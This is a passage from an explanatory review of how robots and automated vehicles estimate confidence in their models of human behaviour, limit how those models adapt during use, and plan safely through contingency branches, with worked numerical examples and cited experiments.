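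In the crossing example, suppose the model includes only the goal of going straight on and starts with equal belief in β = 0, 1 and 5. It then gives a 26% chance that the driver will steer left. If the driver does, belief in β = 5 falls from 33% to under 1%, and the predicted chance of another leftward movement rises to 42%. Confidence returns much more slowly, and the driver has to hold the wheel straight 13 times before β = 5 is again the most probable value, unless the system also forgets old data.

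The predicted chance of steering left never rises above 50%, however long the driver keeps doing it, because the lowest value of β describes someone who acts at random. The robot's predictions become less certain, so it can leave the driver more room, but it doesn't learn the missing goal. Fisac and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of learning. A robot with a short list of goals can hold a joint belief over goals and β. A robot that keeps a single running estimate of its parameters can compute β from that estimate's predictions and re-estimate the parameters when β falls.

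They tested the method by replaying 48 recorded walks by 16 people to a simulated quadcopter (a small four-rotor drone) flying to a goal in the same room. The drone accepted a plan only if the computed probability of a collision was at most 1%. One version estimated β, another fixed it at 10 (high confidence), and a third fixed it at 0.05 (low confidence).

- When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three versions did about equally well.
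- When people walked around the unmapped coffee spill, the version that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance. Both fixed versions came closer to the person and also took longer to reach their goal.
- When people went to two known goals and then to an unknown one, all three versions kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster.

Surprisingly, a drone with permanently low confidence comes closer to people than one that adapts. This may be because a β near zero describes someone who picks a new random direction at every step. After 25 steps, such a person is typically about 5 step lengths from the start, while someone walking purposefully is 25 away. With a lower β, the model therefore covers more directions but can underestimate how far the person gets in any of them. The forward sets of Bansal and colleagues avoid this problem because they include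 every sequence of sufficiently probable actions.

The two fixed values were also at opposite extremes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a well-chosen value between them would have done as well. The walkers were recorded, so they couldn't react to the drone. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) still uses this approach, keeping a joint belief over goals and β and computing the predictions in real time on a graphics processor.

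### Adding confidence to a neural predictor

Many vehicles predict traffic with neural networks that have no list of goals and no β. According to *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026), the accuracy of these networks collapses in unfamiliar traffic, but their forecasts still look plausible and their reported uncertainty does not rise. This is dangerous because, as *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models* (2026) points out, a planner searching for the best-scoring plan will exploit the model's errors wherever the model gives no sign of them.

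*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, by Nakamura and Bansal, adds a confidence estimate from outside the network. The predictor, Trajectron++, outputs a mean and a spread for another driver's future steering and acceleration. The variance is divided by β, which ranges from 1 to 0.03. At 1 the prediction is unchanged, and at 0.03 its standard deviation is 5.8 times as large. After each observed action, Bayes' rule shifts β towards whichever of the two extremes explains the action better. The car then looks up where the other vehicle could be over the next three seconds. This takes about 4 milliseconds, because DeepReach has learned the sets of reachable positions in advance for many ranges of steering and acceleration.

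Confidence tracking was tested on two recorded scenes, with the automated car approaching a junction at 21 metres per second. In the first, a stationary car in the rightmost lane began a U-turn, while Trajectron++ predicted that it would stay still or creep forward. With confidence tracking, the automated car detected a possible collision 52 metres before the stop line and braked to a halt at 4.2 metres per second squared. Without it, the car detected the danger 2 seconds later, 10 metres before the line. Even at the maximum braking of 10 metres per second squared, it needed 22 metres to stop, so it ended up in the middle of the junction and collided.

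In the second scene, a driver ran a stop sign while the surrounding cars waited. Trajectron++ uses the behaviour of neighbouring cars as a cue, so it predicted that this driver would wait too. The car with confidence tracking detected the danger 48 metres before the line and stopped in time. The car without it detected the danger at 6 metres and crashed.

Nakamura and Bansal chose both scenes because they expected the predictor to do badly in them, and they tuned the lower limit of β by hand on the same two scenes. The results show that the mechanism can work, but not how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. The computed set is also not a worst case, because it keeps only the central 7.5% of the predicted distribution for each control.

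A check for unfamiliar inputs can disable the system it protects if it rejects too many of them. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) describes a robot that rejects any estimated body pose that looks too unfamiliar. If it rejected 5% of poses and needed 50 accepted poses in a row to predict motion, it would have no valid prediction in 92.3% of time steps. The system therefore fills a gap with the pose it had predicted for that moment. But it accepts a new motion prediction only after a set number of consecutive poses from real images, because otherwise it could keep basing predictions on its own earlier ones.

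### How soon the alarm can come

Even a good confidence estimate needs several observations. Bajcsy and colleagues computed the shortest possible delay before an alarm signals a mismatch for a robot in their simulated bookshop, using the same method as for other learning times. The robot's model allows two cases. Either the person is walking to the door (β = 1), or the door has no influence on what they do (β = 0). The robot starts with 50% belief in each case, and the alarm goes off when its belief in β = 0 reaches 90%. The person may do anything, including whatever reveals the mismatch soonest.

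Across 1,010 starting positions, the shortest delay ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, or from two to six observations. In the open space near the door, someone who isn't heading for it can walk directly away, and two such observations are enough. In a cramped corner of the shop, the shelves leave only a few ways to move, and each would also make sense for someone heading for the door.

The robot is slower to react to a wrong model if its designer trusted the model and set a low starting belief that it was wrong. From a starting belief of 10%, the robot needs about twice as many observations as from 50%, just as with the belief in a left turn. When Bajcsy and colleagues varied the starting belief in the bookshop, they found that a lower one lengthened the delay.

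Bajcsy and colleagues draw two rules from this. The robot should replan more often than the shortest detection time, or it can't react quickly enough to behaviour outside its model. If it replans every three seconds, it might not act on an alarm raised at 0.9 seconds until about two seconds later. The robot should also be more cautious around people in narrow spaces, where the mismatch takes longer to show. At the modelled walking speed of 0.6 metres per second, a person covers about half a metre in 0.9 seconds and 1.6 metres in 2.72 seconds. A designer could add that distance to the clearance the robot keeps, along with an allowance for replanning and braking. This is a minimum, because real people don't try to reveal that the model is wrong.

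### Corrections that no known preference explains

The robots described so far only watch people. When someone deliberately teaches a robot whose model fits poorly, the robot can instead learn the wrong lesson. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup at an angle and a person pushes the arm to turn the cup upright. If the robot's model has a weight for distance from the table but none for the angle of the cup, an ordinary update will change the distance weight, because the push probably changed the arm's height a little. The robot then carries the cup at a different height, and the person has to correct that too.

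Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, detect such cases by checking whether the push was an efficient way to change anything in the model. They compare the actual push u with u*, the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the modelled features:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

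Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight the model gives to human effort. For a push of strength 5, the difference between the squares is about 1 if it took a push of at least 4.9 to change the height that much. If a push of 1 would have been enough, the difference is 24 and the confidence is 24 times lower. The robot then uses earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew to estimate the probability that this push concerned something in its model. It scales its learning step accordingly, so a push that the model can't explain hardly changes the model.

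Twelve volunteers tested this on four household tasks with a seven-jointed arm. In the two tasks where they corrected something missing from the model, the arm's final behaviour was significantly closer to what they had to teach than with ordinary learning, and its weights changed less along the way. In the other two tasks there was no significant difference, so the extra caution did no measurable harm. The volunteers noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't feel that the robot understood them or completed the task any better. That makes sense, because the method stops the robot from learning something false but doesn't teach it what the person meant.

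Later researchers have tried to fill that gap. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, in which the person moves the robot arm from places where the missing feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from above a laptop to well away from it. A neural network learns the feature from a few of these movements. In the paper's own method, the person moves an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the object can explain the correction.

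Robots can also ask people for the information they lack. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot looks for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations, since people keep a feature steady when they consistently pay attention to it. The robot then explains in ordinary language which features it is uncertain about and requests demonstrations that address them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses targeted questions about preferences. It assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features, so the questions can determine how much each feature matters but can't identify features missing from the list.

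### How errors in the model affect what it infers

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters how much damage a small error does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for systems that infer a person's reward, a numerical description of what the person wants. They measured the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how the person acts and how the model predicts they act.

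Their first result is that, in tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can make the system's inferences badly wrong. They construct a person for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible value. But the construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data, and ordinary human biases are unlikely to do that.

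The second result covers smoother behaviour. Hong and colleagues assume that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the behavioural model

Halving the error in the model halves this limit. The assumption roughly rules out a person who becomes less likely to take an action as a reward grows, then more likely again as it grows further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where the assumption fails.

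They also tested the relationship with a computer game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad and the system infers the pad's position from how they fly. The ten players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made the assumed behaviour more like the players' real behaviour, the inferred position became more accurate, with no sudden failures. This is reassuring for typical errors, but the limit is an average over common situations and gives little information about rare ones. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the limit where the assumption fails could get a very bad inference without knowing.

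The type of error matters as well as its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that wrongly treating people as noisily rational did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because a larger one is too many steps away for them to consider. A system that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the person values the nearby reward almost as much as the larger one. A low β wouldn't correct this, because the person's choices aren't random.

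### Noise, misfit and false confidence

A low β shows that the model has been predicting badly, but not why. Take the driver who turns left on 60% of trips, and suppose the model has only the 80% hypothesis. If β falls to 0.29 of its normal value, the predicted probability drops from 80% to 60%, which is correct. But the same β would fit both an erratic driver who usually means to turn left and a perfectly consistent driver who has an errand to the left on three trips out of five. The right response to the erratic driver is to leave more room, while the consistent driver needs a better model, perhaps one that includes the day of the week.

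Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a missing preference from a wrong assumption about how people make mistakes. In one trial they asked people to keep a cup close to the table, a preference the robot's model did include. According to the formula, the best path dropped to table height immediately, but most people lowered the cup gradually because it felt more natural. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy and was inconclusive, but all 12 together gave a clear answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that β for people who rate the output of AI systems can't be determined without a known reward to calibrate against. This is because doubling all the values and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged. A robotics team can calibrate by measuring β on tasks where it has told people what to aim for. An estimate well below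 that level then suggests a wrong model more than ordinary clumsiness.

High confidence can be misleading too. In another of Bobu and colleagues' trials, people had to keep the cup away from their bodies, a preference missing from the model. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, which the model could represent as a preference. From such a path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people's paths did not avoid the laptop, and the robot's confidence fell when the data were combined. A wrong model that fits the data goes unnoticed until the data include a situation it fits badly.

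A machine's own habits can prevent such situations from arising. The hypothesis that fits best can depend on what the machine does, so *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) defines the best-fitting set separately for each action. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) analyses false beliefs that correctly predict the average result of the action the learner keeps taking. Suppose that when an automated car edges x metres into a lane, the driver behind brakes by 1 + 0.5x metres per second squared on average, but the car's model has learned to predict x. If the car always edges in by 2 metres, both formulas give 2, and every encounter seems to confirm the model. The first time it edges in by 3 metres, the model predicts braking of 3, but the driver brakes by only 2.5. Edging in by 1 metre would have exposed the error more safely, because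 the driver would have braked by 1.5 instead of the predicted 1.

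## Choosing what may change and limiting how far and how fast

A wrong model can go unnoticed for a long time, so designers also limit what a model can learn by choosing which parameters may change during use, and how far and how fast.

### From a few goals to a whole network

The most restricted models update only the probabilities of a short list of goals. Suppose a car's model allows two manoeuvres, and the driver steers left with 27% probability under one and 73% under the other. The prediction is always a weighted average of the two, so it stays between 27% and 73% whatever the model observes. A team can compute exactly which probabilities the model can reach and test the planner across that whole range, but the model can never learn a third manoeuvre.

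A few preference weights give the model more freedom. With one weight on reaching the goal and another on avoiding obstacles, it can represent any trade-off between them, including ones nobody listed. But exact analysis soon becomes impractical. Sambhus, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance*, describe a four-legged robot whose model of its operator has four adjustable weights. Together with the robot's two position coordinates and its heading, these make seven dimensions, and a grid with 50 points along each dimension would have about 780 billion points.

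A neural network has too many weights for a grid, but a designer can freeze most of them. In *Human Motion Prediction using Semi-adaptable Neural Networks*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2018) let only the last layer change. Their network predicted where a person's right wrist would be over the next 0.15 seconds while the person and a robot assembled a desktop computer together. The earlier layers turn the wrist's last three positions into 40 features. The last layer computes the next three positions as weighted sums of these features, using 369 adjustable numbers.

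Because the output is a weighted sum, adapting the last layer is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to points, and the system can compute an error bound with each prediction. In the wrist experiment, the 95% regions contained the true position in most situations, but the prediction failed when the wrist suddenly sped up. The weighted sum also means that limiting how far the weights change limits how far the prediction changes. If the feature vector has Euclidean length 2 and the weight vector for one coordinate moves by 0.05, the predicted coordinate moves by at most 0.1.

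Cheng and colleagues found that their method predicted more accurately than an earlier algorithm that adapts every weight by gradient descent. The two methods also use different update rules, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from freezing the earlier layers.

A network that can change all its weights can learn entirely new features, but it is much harder to analyse, because a small change in an early layer can alter predictions everywhere. It can also predict badly when data are scarce. *Towards Predicting Any Human Trajectory In Context* (Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma, 2025) compared several ways of adapting a pedestrian predictor to new places. The predictor makes 20 guesses about where each person will end up, and the table gives the average error of the best guess. WildTrack contains real camera footage, and JTA contains scenes from a virtual world.

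| What changes | WildTrack, all examples | WildTrack, a tenth | JTA, all examples | JTA, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3 pixels | 36.3 pixels | 1.97 m | 1.97 m |
| The final prediction layers | 34.7 pixels | 35.9 pixels | 1.07 m | 1.32 m |
| All weights | 34.5 pixels | 39.4 pixels | 0.76 m | 1.09 m |
| Only the examples in the input | 28.3 pixels | 35.0 pixels | 0.85 m | 0.96 m |

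On WildTrack, retraining all the weights on a tenth of the examples made the predictor worse than not retraining it. On JTA, where the original predictor was much less accurate, retraining everything beat retraining only the final layers, even with few examples. Freezing most of a network is therefore safer when the network already fits the new place reasonably well, but it sacrifices more accuracy when the new place is very different.

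In the last row of the table, no weights change. The predictor receives recorded walks from the same place alongside the walk it has to predict. It first picks walks with similar motion at a similar spot and makes a prediction, then picks walks whose whole path resembles that prediction. Choosing the examples at random instead raised the error on JTA from 0.85 to 1.08 metres. This version also had extra training in how to use examples, so its results are not quite comparable with those in the other rows.

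Learning through examples is easy to undo, because deleting the examples restores exactly the model the team tested. A reviewer can also look up which walks influenced a particular prediction. But no team can test every combination of examples, because there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 8 walks out of 1,000.

Other recent work also restricts what may change. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes a shift from unconstrained updating to small modules and gates. One method it covers freezes the forecaster and trains only small correction modules at its input and output. *AdaJEPA* normally includes a safeguard against collapse, in which a network gives every situation nearly the same internal description, making its predictions easy to get right but useless. When each update was a single step that changed only the last layers, the planner performed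 about as well without the safeguard.

How much of a model needs to change may also depend on how long it has to learn. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) studied a model that predicts how an unfamiliar object moves when a robot pushes it. Adapting within a single episode mainly removed a constant offset from the predictions, while correcting errors that depended on the robot's action required training on many episodes. If the same is true of models of people, a designer could let a few offset values change during an encounter and leave everything else to retraining between encounters.

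### Limiting speed and distance

For a model that learns by gradient steps, the simplest limit is a cap on the size of each step. Suppose the learning rate is 0.05, the system shortens any gradient longer than 1 to length 1, and it updates ten times a second. The estimate can move by at most 0.05 per update, or 0.5 a second, so getting from 0.1 to 0.9 takes at least 1.6 seconds whatever the person does. But the cap doesn't limit how far the estimate can move in total, and in ten seconds it could move by 5.

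An anchor, which is a fixed and tested set of parameter values, can provide that second limit. At each update, the system moves the estimate 10% of the way back to the anchor and then adds the new step. If d is the distance from the anchor, then

new d ≤ 0.9 × d + 0.05

At a distance of 0.5, the pull back is 0.05, which cancels the largest possible step, so an estimate that starts at the anchor can never move more than 0.5 from it. In general, the greatest distance is the largest step divided by the fraction pulled back.

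Projection is more direct. After each update, the system checks whether the estimate is still inside an allowed set and, if not, moves it to the nearest point in the set. Sambhus and colleagues use projection to keep their operator's weights in a range where the model makes sense, but it can also keep an estimate inside a range that a team has tested. The table shows how far an estimate that starts at the anchor could move under each limit.

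| Limit | After 1 second | After 10 seconds | After an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped steps only | 0.5 | 5 | 1,800 |
| Capped steps and a 10% pull | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Capped steps and projection to within 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All these limits restrict useful learning as much as harmful learning. If a person's true weight is 0.8 from the anchor, a model whose weight can move only 0.5 will never represent that person correctly.

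An anchor also distorts estimates that are well inside its limit. Suppose the walker who chooses between a direct step and a wide step around obstacles has a true weight of 0.9 on obstacles, and the anchor is at 0.5. With β = 1, the walker takes the wide step only 69% of the time. The direct steps cancel much of the movement from the wide ones, and the estimate hovers around 0.64. Even if the walker took the wide step every time, the estimate would rise only to about 0.84.

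Shortening the gradients introduces another error, because the cap shortens only the longest ones, which come from surprising actions. For the same walker without an anchor, once the estimate is above 0.5, the cap reduces the effect of every direct step but not of any wide step. The estimate drifts past the true value of 0.9 and would settle around 1.12 if nothing kept it below 1. Gradients in this example are never longer than 2, so the designer could remove the cap and halve the step size to 0.025. This would keep the speed limit at 0.5 a second and centre the estimate on the true value.

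The pull towards the anchor also erases what the model has learned. If the person walks behind a pillar and the pull continues without new data, half of the learned difference disappears in about 0.7 seconds. A 1% pull would preserve it ten times as long but would allow a distance of 5, unless the designer also made the steps ten times smaller. These quantities are related by

greatest distance = top speed × memory

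where the memory is the time between updates divided by the fraction pulled back, or one second in the original example. A designer can choose any two of the three, and the third follows. Applying the pull only when a new observation arrives keeps the same distance limit and prevents the loss behind the pillar.

### Limits on weights and limits on behaviour

The distance between two sets of weights can be a poor guide to how differently the model will behave, as with the legged robot. Its operator steers with a joystick, and the robot blends in some of its own planned motion. To plan, it predicts the operator's next command using weights for reaching the target, facing the right way, saving effort and avoiding obstacles. It adjusts these weights ten times a second to reduce the gap between predicted and actual commands.

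Sambhus and colleagues tested the adaptation on simulated operators who cared four times as much about reaching the target position as about saving effort. The model started with effort weighted five times as heavily as reaching the target. Without adaptation, the median prediction error was 0.262, and the robot entered the 0.5-metre safety margin around an obstacle in 8 of 10 trials. With adaptation at three step sizes, each ten times the last, the error fell to 0.117, 0.089 and 0.093, and the robot entered the margin in 0, 2 and 0 of 10 trials.

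Ten trials per setting are too few to determine which step size is safest, and the poor starting weights left a lot of room for improvement. The researchers also ran 50 trials with ten human participants and had no collisions, but these trials compared shared control with fully manual control, so they don't measure the effect of adaptation. Shared control roughly halved the operators' effort, and the distance kept from obstacles did not differ significantly.

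The model improved its predictions even though its weights did not necessarily reach the operator's true values. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the predicted command unchanged, so the commands contain no information about their scale. The model was also slightly wrong about the task, because the simulated operators steered through intermediate points while the model considered only the final target.

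A simple limit on how far the weights move is unreliable, because a longer move can change the predictions less than a shorter one. Suppose two weights matter only through their ratio. Moving them from (1, 1) to (2, 2), a distance of 1.4, doesn't change the predictions. Moving them from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.4), a distance of only 0.3, quadruples the relative importance of the second weight. A limit of 0.5 would allow this second move but block the first.

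A designer can avoid this by fixing one weight at 1 and adapting only the others. Alternatively, the designer can choose test situations and limit how far the model's predictions in them may move from the anchor's. This also works for neural networks, whose individual weights have no clear meaning, but it controls predictions only in situations similar to the chosen ones.

### Changing the update rule itself

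StROL, a method by Mehta and colleagues, adds a learned correction to each update so that more human actions move the estimate towards the person's true weights. The researchers call the set of actions that do this for a given estimate the basin of attraction.

Someone teaching a robot arm to keep a cup away from a pitcher can push so hard that the action falls outside the basin. The estimate then overshoots, the person has to correct it again, and the arm may alternate between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it.

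The robot can't check during use whether an action lies inside the basin, because it doesn't know the true weights. For training before use, the designer supplies a prior, which describes the preferences people are likely to have, and a model of how imprecisely they act. The training program draws true weights from the prior, simulates people teaching the robot those weights, and adjusts the correction accordingly.

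In one example, a person pushes a robot arm to teach it whether to avoid carrying a cup over a laptop. Under the original rule, similar pushes could lead the robot to opposite conclusions. After training, one broad range of pushes taught it to avoid the laptop, and the opposite range taught it to ignore the laptop. With the correction, unclear pushes move the robot's estimate towards one of the preferences the designer expects.

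Mehta and colleagues tested StROL on 250 simulated drivers, who wanted either to overtake the robot car or to follow it, and on 100 simulated people teaching a robot arm. When the simulated people behaved as in training, StROL learned more accurately than the alternatives, which included plain gradient steps, a rule that changes only one weight at a time, and Bobu and colleagues' method of discounting pushes the model can't explain. In the arm task, StROL remained more accurate than the alternatives as the simulated people became less precise.

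When the prior was wrong, StROL lost its advantage in both the arm and driving tasks but did no worse than the existing rules. One likely reason is the cap on the correction, which keeps a wrong correction from overwhelming what the person is teaching. Mehta and colleagues also trained a complete update rule from scratch. It did comparatively well in the driving task but less well in the more complicated arm task, which suggests keeping the designer's rule as a base.

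In the study with 12 volunteers, the prior included only two of the three tasks. The significance tests combined the tasks, so StROL's better average result doesn't show how well it handled the task missing from the prior. With the older rules, some volunteers gave up after a few corrections. The robot started afresh in each trial, so the study gives no evidence of how the estimate would drift over weeks of use.

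A team that adds such a correction has to recalculate its speed limits. The correction can be as large as the original update, so the combined step can be twice as long. A limit of 0.5 per second then becomes 1 per second unless the designer caps the combined step. Mehta and colleagues recommend a smaller correction when the designer has no reliable prior or model of the person.

### Forgetting old evidence

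A belief updated by Bayes' rule has no step size to cap, but a designer can limit it by making the model forget. Before each update, the system mixes in a small share of an even prior. With two hypotheses and a share of 2%,

mixed belief = 0.98 × old belief + 0.02 × 0.5

If the belief in the true manoeuvre starts at one in a million and each observation has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the model now reaches 90% in 15 observations instead of 40, largely because the first mix raises the belief to 1%.

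With two hypotheses, this is mathematically the same as assuming a 1% chance that the person changes plans between observations, so it lowers steady confidence by the same amount. At a ratio of 1.5 the belief levels off at about 98%, which is enough for most purposes. At a ratio of 1.1 it levels off just under 91%, and getting from 50% to 90% takes about 45 observations instead of 24.

Mixing also limits the damage from misleading evidence. If no observation has a ratio above 1.5, a false belief can't rise above about 98%, however long the misleading evidence lasts. Eight contrary observations at that ratio are then enough to bring it back to 50%.

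Another way to forget is to give older observations less weight. Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, describe a robot with five candidate models of the person sharing control with it. The simplest is a person who ignores the robot's help, and the others anticipate it through more and more rounds of reasoning. At short intervals, the robot compares how the system moved with what each candidate predicted, and updates a running total for each:

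new total = λ × old total + latest error

Candidates with lower totals get higher probabilities. The forgetting factor λ controls how quickly old errors lose weight. With λ = 0.98 and an interval of 0.06 seconds, an error from three seconds ago would have about a third of its original weight.

However, Ascencio Trejo and colleagues set λ to 1 in both of their experiments, so old observations kept their full weight. The people were simulated, and the task was known and didn't change. In the first experiment, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between one simulated person's true mix of behaviours and the estimate fell from 0.471 to 0.002 in eight seconds. In the second, with a two-jointed robot arm, the divergence in the hardest case fell only from 0.946 to 0.476 in a minute. The estimator can therefore identify a person whose behaviour is steady, quickly in some systems and slowly in others,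 but neither experiment tested it on someone who gets tired or changes strategy.

Cheng and colleagues did use forgetting, with a factor of 0.998 at about 20 observations a second, so an observation's influence halves in about 17 seconds. In least-squares learning, forgetting has a side effect that control engineers call windup. The update rule makes larger corrections to model weights for which there is little recent data. While a person's hand stays still, the data on most kinds of movement fade, and the corresponding corrections grow by 0.2% with every observation. After a minute they are 11 times as large, and a single noisy measurement could then change the weights sharply. A designer can prevent this by capping the size of the corrections or by pausing the updates while the data contain nothing new.

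### Losing earlier skills

A network that keeps training on new data can also lose abilities it should have kept, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *H2C*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor of vehicle movements on one traffic scene after another. After it trained on an intersection in the United States, its miss rate there, meaning the share of predicted endpoints that fell outside a small area around the true one, was 21.6%. The miss rate at that intersection rose to 28.5% after the predictor learned a roundabout, and to 50.4% after it learned a second one.

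A cap on step size only delays this, because enough small steps add up to a large change. A strong anchor would prevent it but also keep the network from learning the roundabouts. Lin and colleagues address the problem with replay, in which the system stores a small sample of old data and trains on it together with the new data. They choose half of the sample for variety and half at random. The system also stores the network's original prediction for each example and penalises later versions for departing from it, which in effect anchors the predictions instead of the weights.

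After eight scenes, a network without replay had an average miss rate of 32.5%, while one that stored about 0.8% of the training samples for replay had an average of 5.1%. A network trained on all the scenes together had a miss rate of 4.1%, so replay removed most of the difference.

The choice of stored data mattered a great deal. With an existing method that stores a purely random sample, the miss rate after three scenes had risen by 37.6 percentage points at the intersection and 12.8 points at the first roundabout. With the mixed sample, the rise at the intersection was only about one point. Lin and colleagues suspect that random sampling did worse at the intersection because the roundabout had twice as much training data and so took up about twice as much of the sample. If so, a random sample gives the least protection to situations that are rare in the data, and some of those may be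 dangerous.

The scenes in these experiments always came in the same order, and order can have a large effect. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, trained four methods on four road layouts in all 24 possible orders, three times each, for 288 runs. Order accounted for 65 to 91% of the variation in two standard measures, which were the error on each layout just after training on it and how much that error changed later.

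Almost all of this effect came from the first layout. The smallest dataset was too small for an untrained network to learn from, so orders that began with it did badly. After the first stage, order mattered about as much as the random differences between repeated runs. The ranking of the four methods reversed completely between two orders that differed only in the last two layouts, although the leader's advantage was within the noise both times. A comparison based on one order is therefore weak evidence that one replay method is better than another, but the reduction in forgetting that Lin and colleagues found is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

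Li and colleagues' result is a reason for a team deploying a model to train it on large and varied data before allowing any adaptation. The team can then reset the model after each encounter so that it doesn't gradually lose its earlier skills. To keep learning from new places, the system can store the unfamiliar situations it meets and add them to the next round of training data, as Wang and colleagues propose. The vehicle then adapts only briefly and within tight limits, and the larger changes happen offline, where the team can test the new version before anyone relies on it.

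## Acting safely while the model is still learning

Even a model that can change only within tight limits makes uncertain predictions about a person at the start of each encounter, and the machine has to act while the model is still learning. Suppose the automated car at the crossing can safely turn left if the oncoming driver turns too, but has to give way if the driver goes straight on. Their paths would cross 20 metres ahead. The car is travelling at 8 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 8 metres to stop. It can therefore drive on for 12 metres, or 1.5 seconds, before it has to brake.

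One policy is to act on the most probable prediction. If the model starts with a 50% probability that the driver will turn left, a single observation with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of a left turn raises it to 60%, and a car with this policy begins its own turn. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the driver will go straight on in 40% of such cases, and the car will have to detect the error in time to stop.

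The opposite policy is for the car to brake and wait until nothing the driver might do could lead to a collision. This is safe but slow, and in dense traffic the car may never move, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem.

A third policy guards against both manoeuvres until a set time and then commits to one. It works only if the car can still stop when that time comes:

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ d

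Here v is the car's speed, t is the time until it commits, a is its deceleration when braking and d is the distance to the point where the paths cross. If the car learns the driver's intention from six observations in 0.6 seconds, it can keep its speed of 8 metres per second. If the driver's movement is so ambiguous that learning takes 2.4 seconds, the car has to approach at 6.3 metres per second or less.

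The fourth policy has no set time. The car works out in advance how its belief would change after each thing the driver might do, and chooses actions that are safe in every case. It can then go ahead as soon as the driver's movement is clear, or slow down if it stays ambiguous.

### Contingency planning

Engineers call the third policy contingency planning, and the moment of commitment is the branching time. The plan has the shape of a tree, with a shared first part and then a separate branch for each thing the person might do. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of the field, include a 2010 planner by Hardy and Campbell among the early examples for road vehicles. Bajcsy and colleagues use a later version of that planner, which minimises

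cost of the shared part + Σ b(g) × cost of the branch for g

where b(g) is the belief in manoeuvre g. The shared part counts collisions with every manoeuvre, while each branch counts collisions only with its own. Because collisions are costs here, a branch with a belief of 1% gets only 1% of the weight it would have if it were certain, and the plan may accept a dangerous branch that is improbable enough. Zheng and colleagues describe a stricter form in which every branch has to satisfy the safety limits, however improbable it is.

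A plan that keeps a car safe for five seconds may leave it with no way to avoid a collision in the sixth. Zheng and colleagues recommend that every branch of the plan end in a state from which the car can certainly stay safe, such as being stopped clear of traffic.

Changing the branching time moves the plan between the first two policies. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a simulated car approaching a pedestrian in the middle of the road, who may walk on to one side or turn back to the other. If the branching time is at the start, the car has to pick a side immediately, and if it considers both directions equally likely, it has a 50% chance of heading for a collision. If the branching time is at the end of the plan, the car has to allow for both directions throughout, so it brakes hard. With a branching time in between,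 the car moves forward in a way that it can continue safely whichever way the pedestrian goes.

These planners assume that the car will know the person's intention by the branching time. Peters and colleagues keep the belief fixed until then and afterwards treat one hypothesis as certain, and *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) makes the same assumption. This assumption makes the problem much easier to solve, but it means each branch is planned for only one possible intention. If the model hasn't learned enough by the branching time, the car may be in a position where no manoeuvre is safe against everything the person might still do.

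### The intersection experiment

Bajcsy and colleagues set the branching time to the longest time their model could need to become 90% sure of either manoeuvre. They compared this with guarding throughout and with committing after 0.33 seconds, a time chosen by rule of thumb. In simulations of the crossing, they varied the cars' initial speeds and whether the starting belief was correct, evenly split or wrong.

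| Policy | Starting belief | Smallest gap between the cars (average) | Distance left to the goal (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard throughout | Not used | 0.73 m | 6.88 m |
| Commit at 0.33 s | Correct | 0.19 m | 5.13 m |
| Commit at 0.33 s | Even | −0.76 m | 6.10 m |
| Commit at 0.33 s | Wrong | −1.55 m | 5.13 m |
| Commit at the worst-case time | Correct | 0.58 m | 2.33 m |
| Commit at the worst-case time | Even | 0.55 m | 3.42 m |
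| Commit at the worst-case time | Wrong | 0.54 m | 5.25 m |

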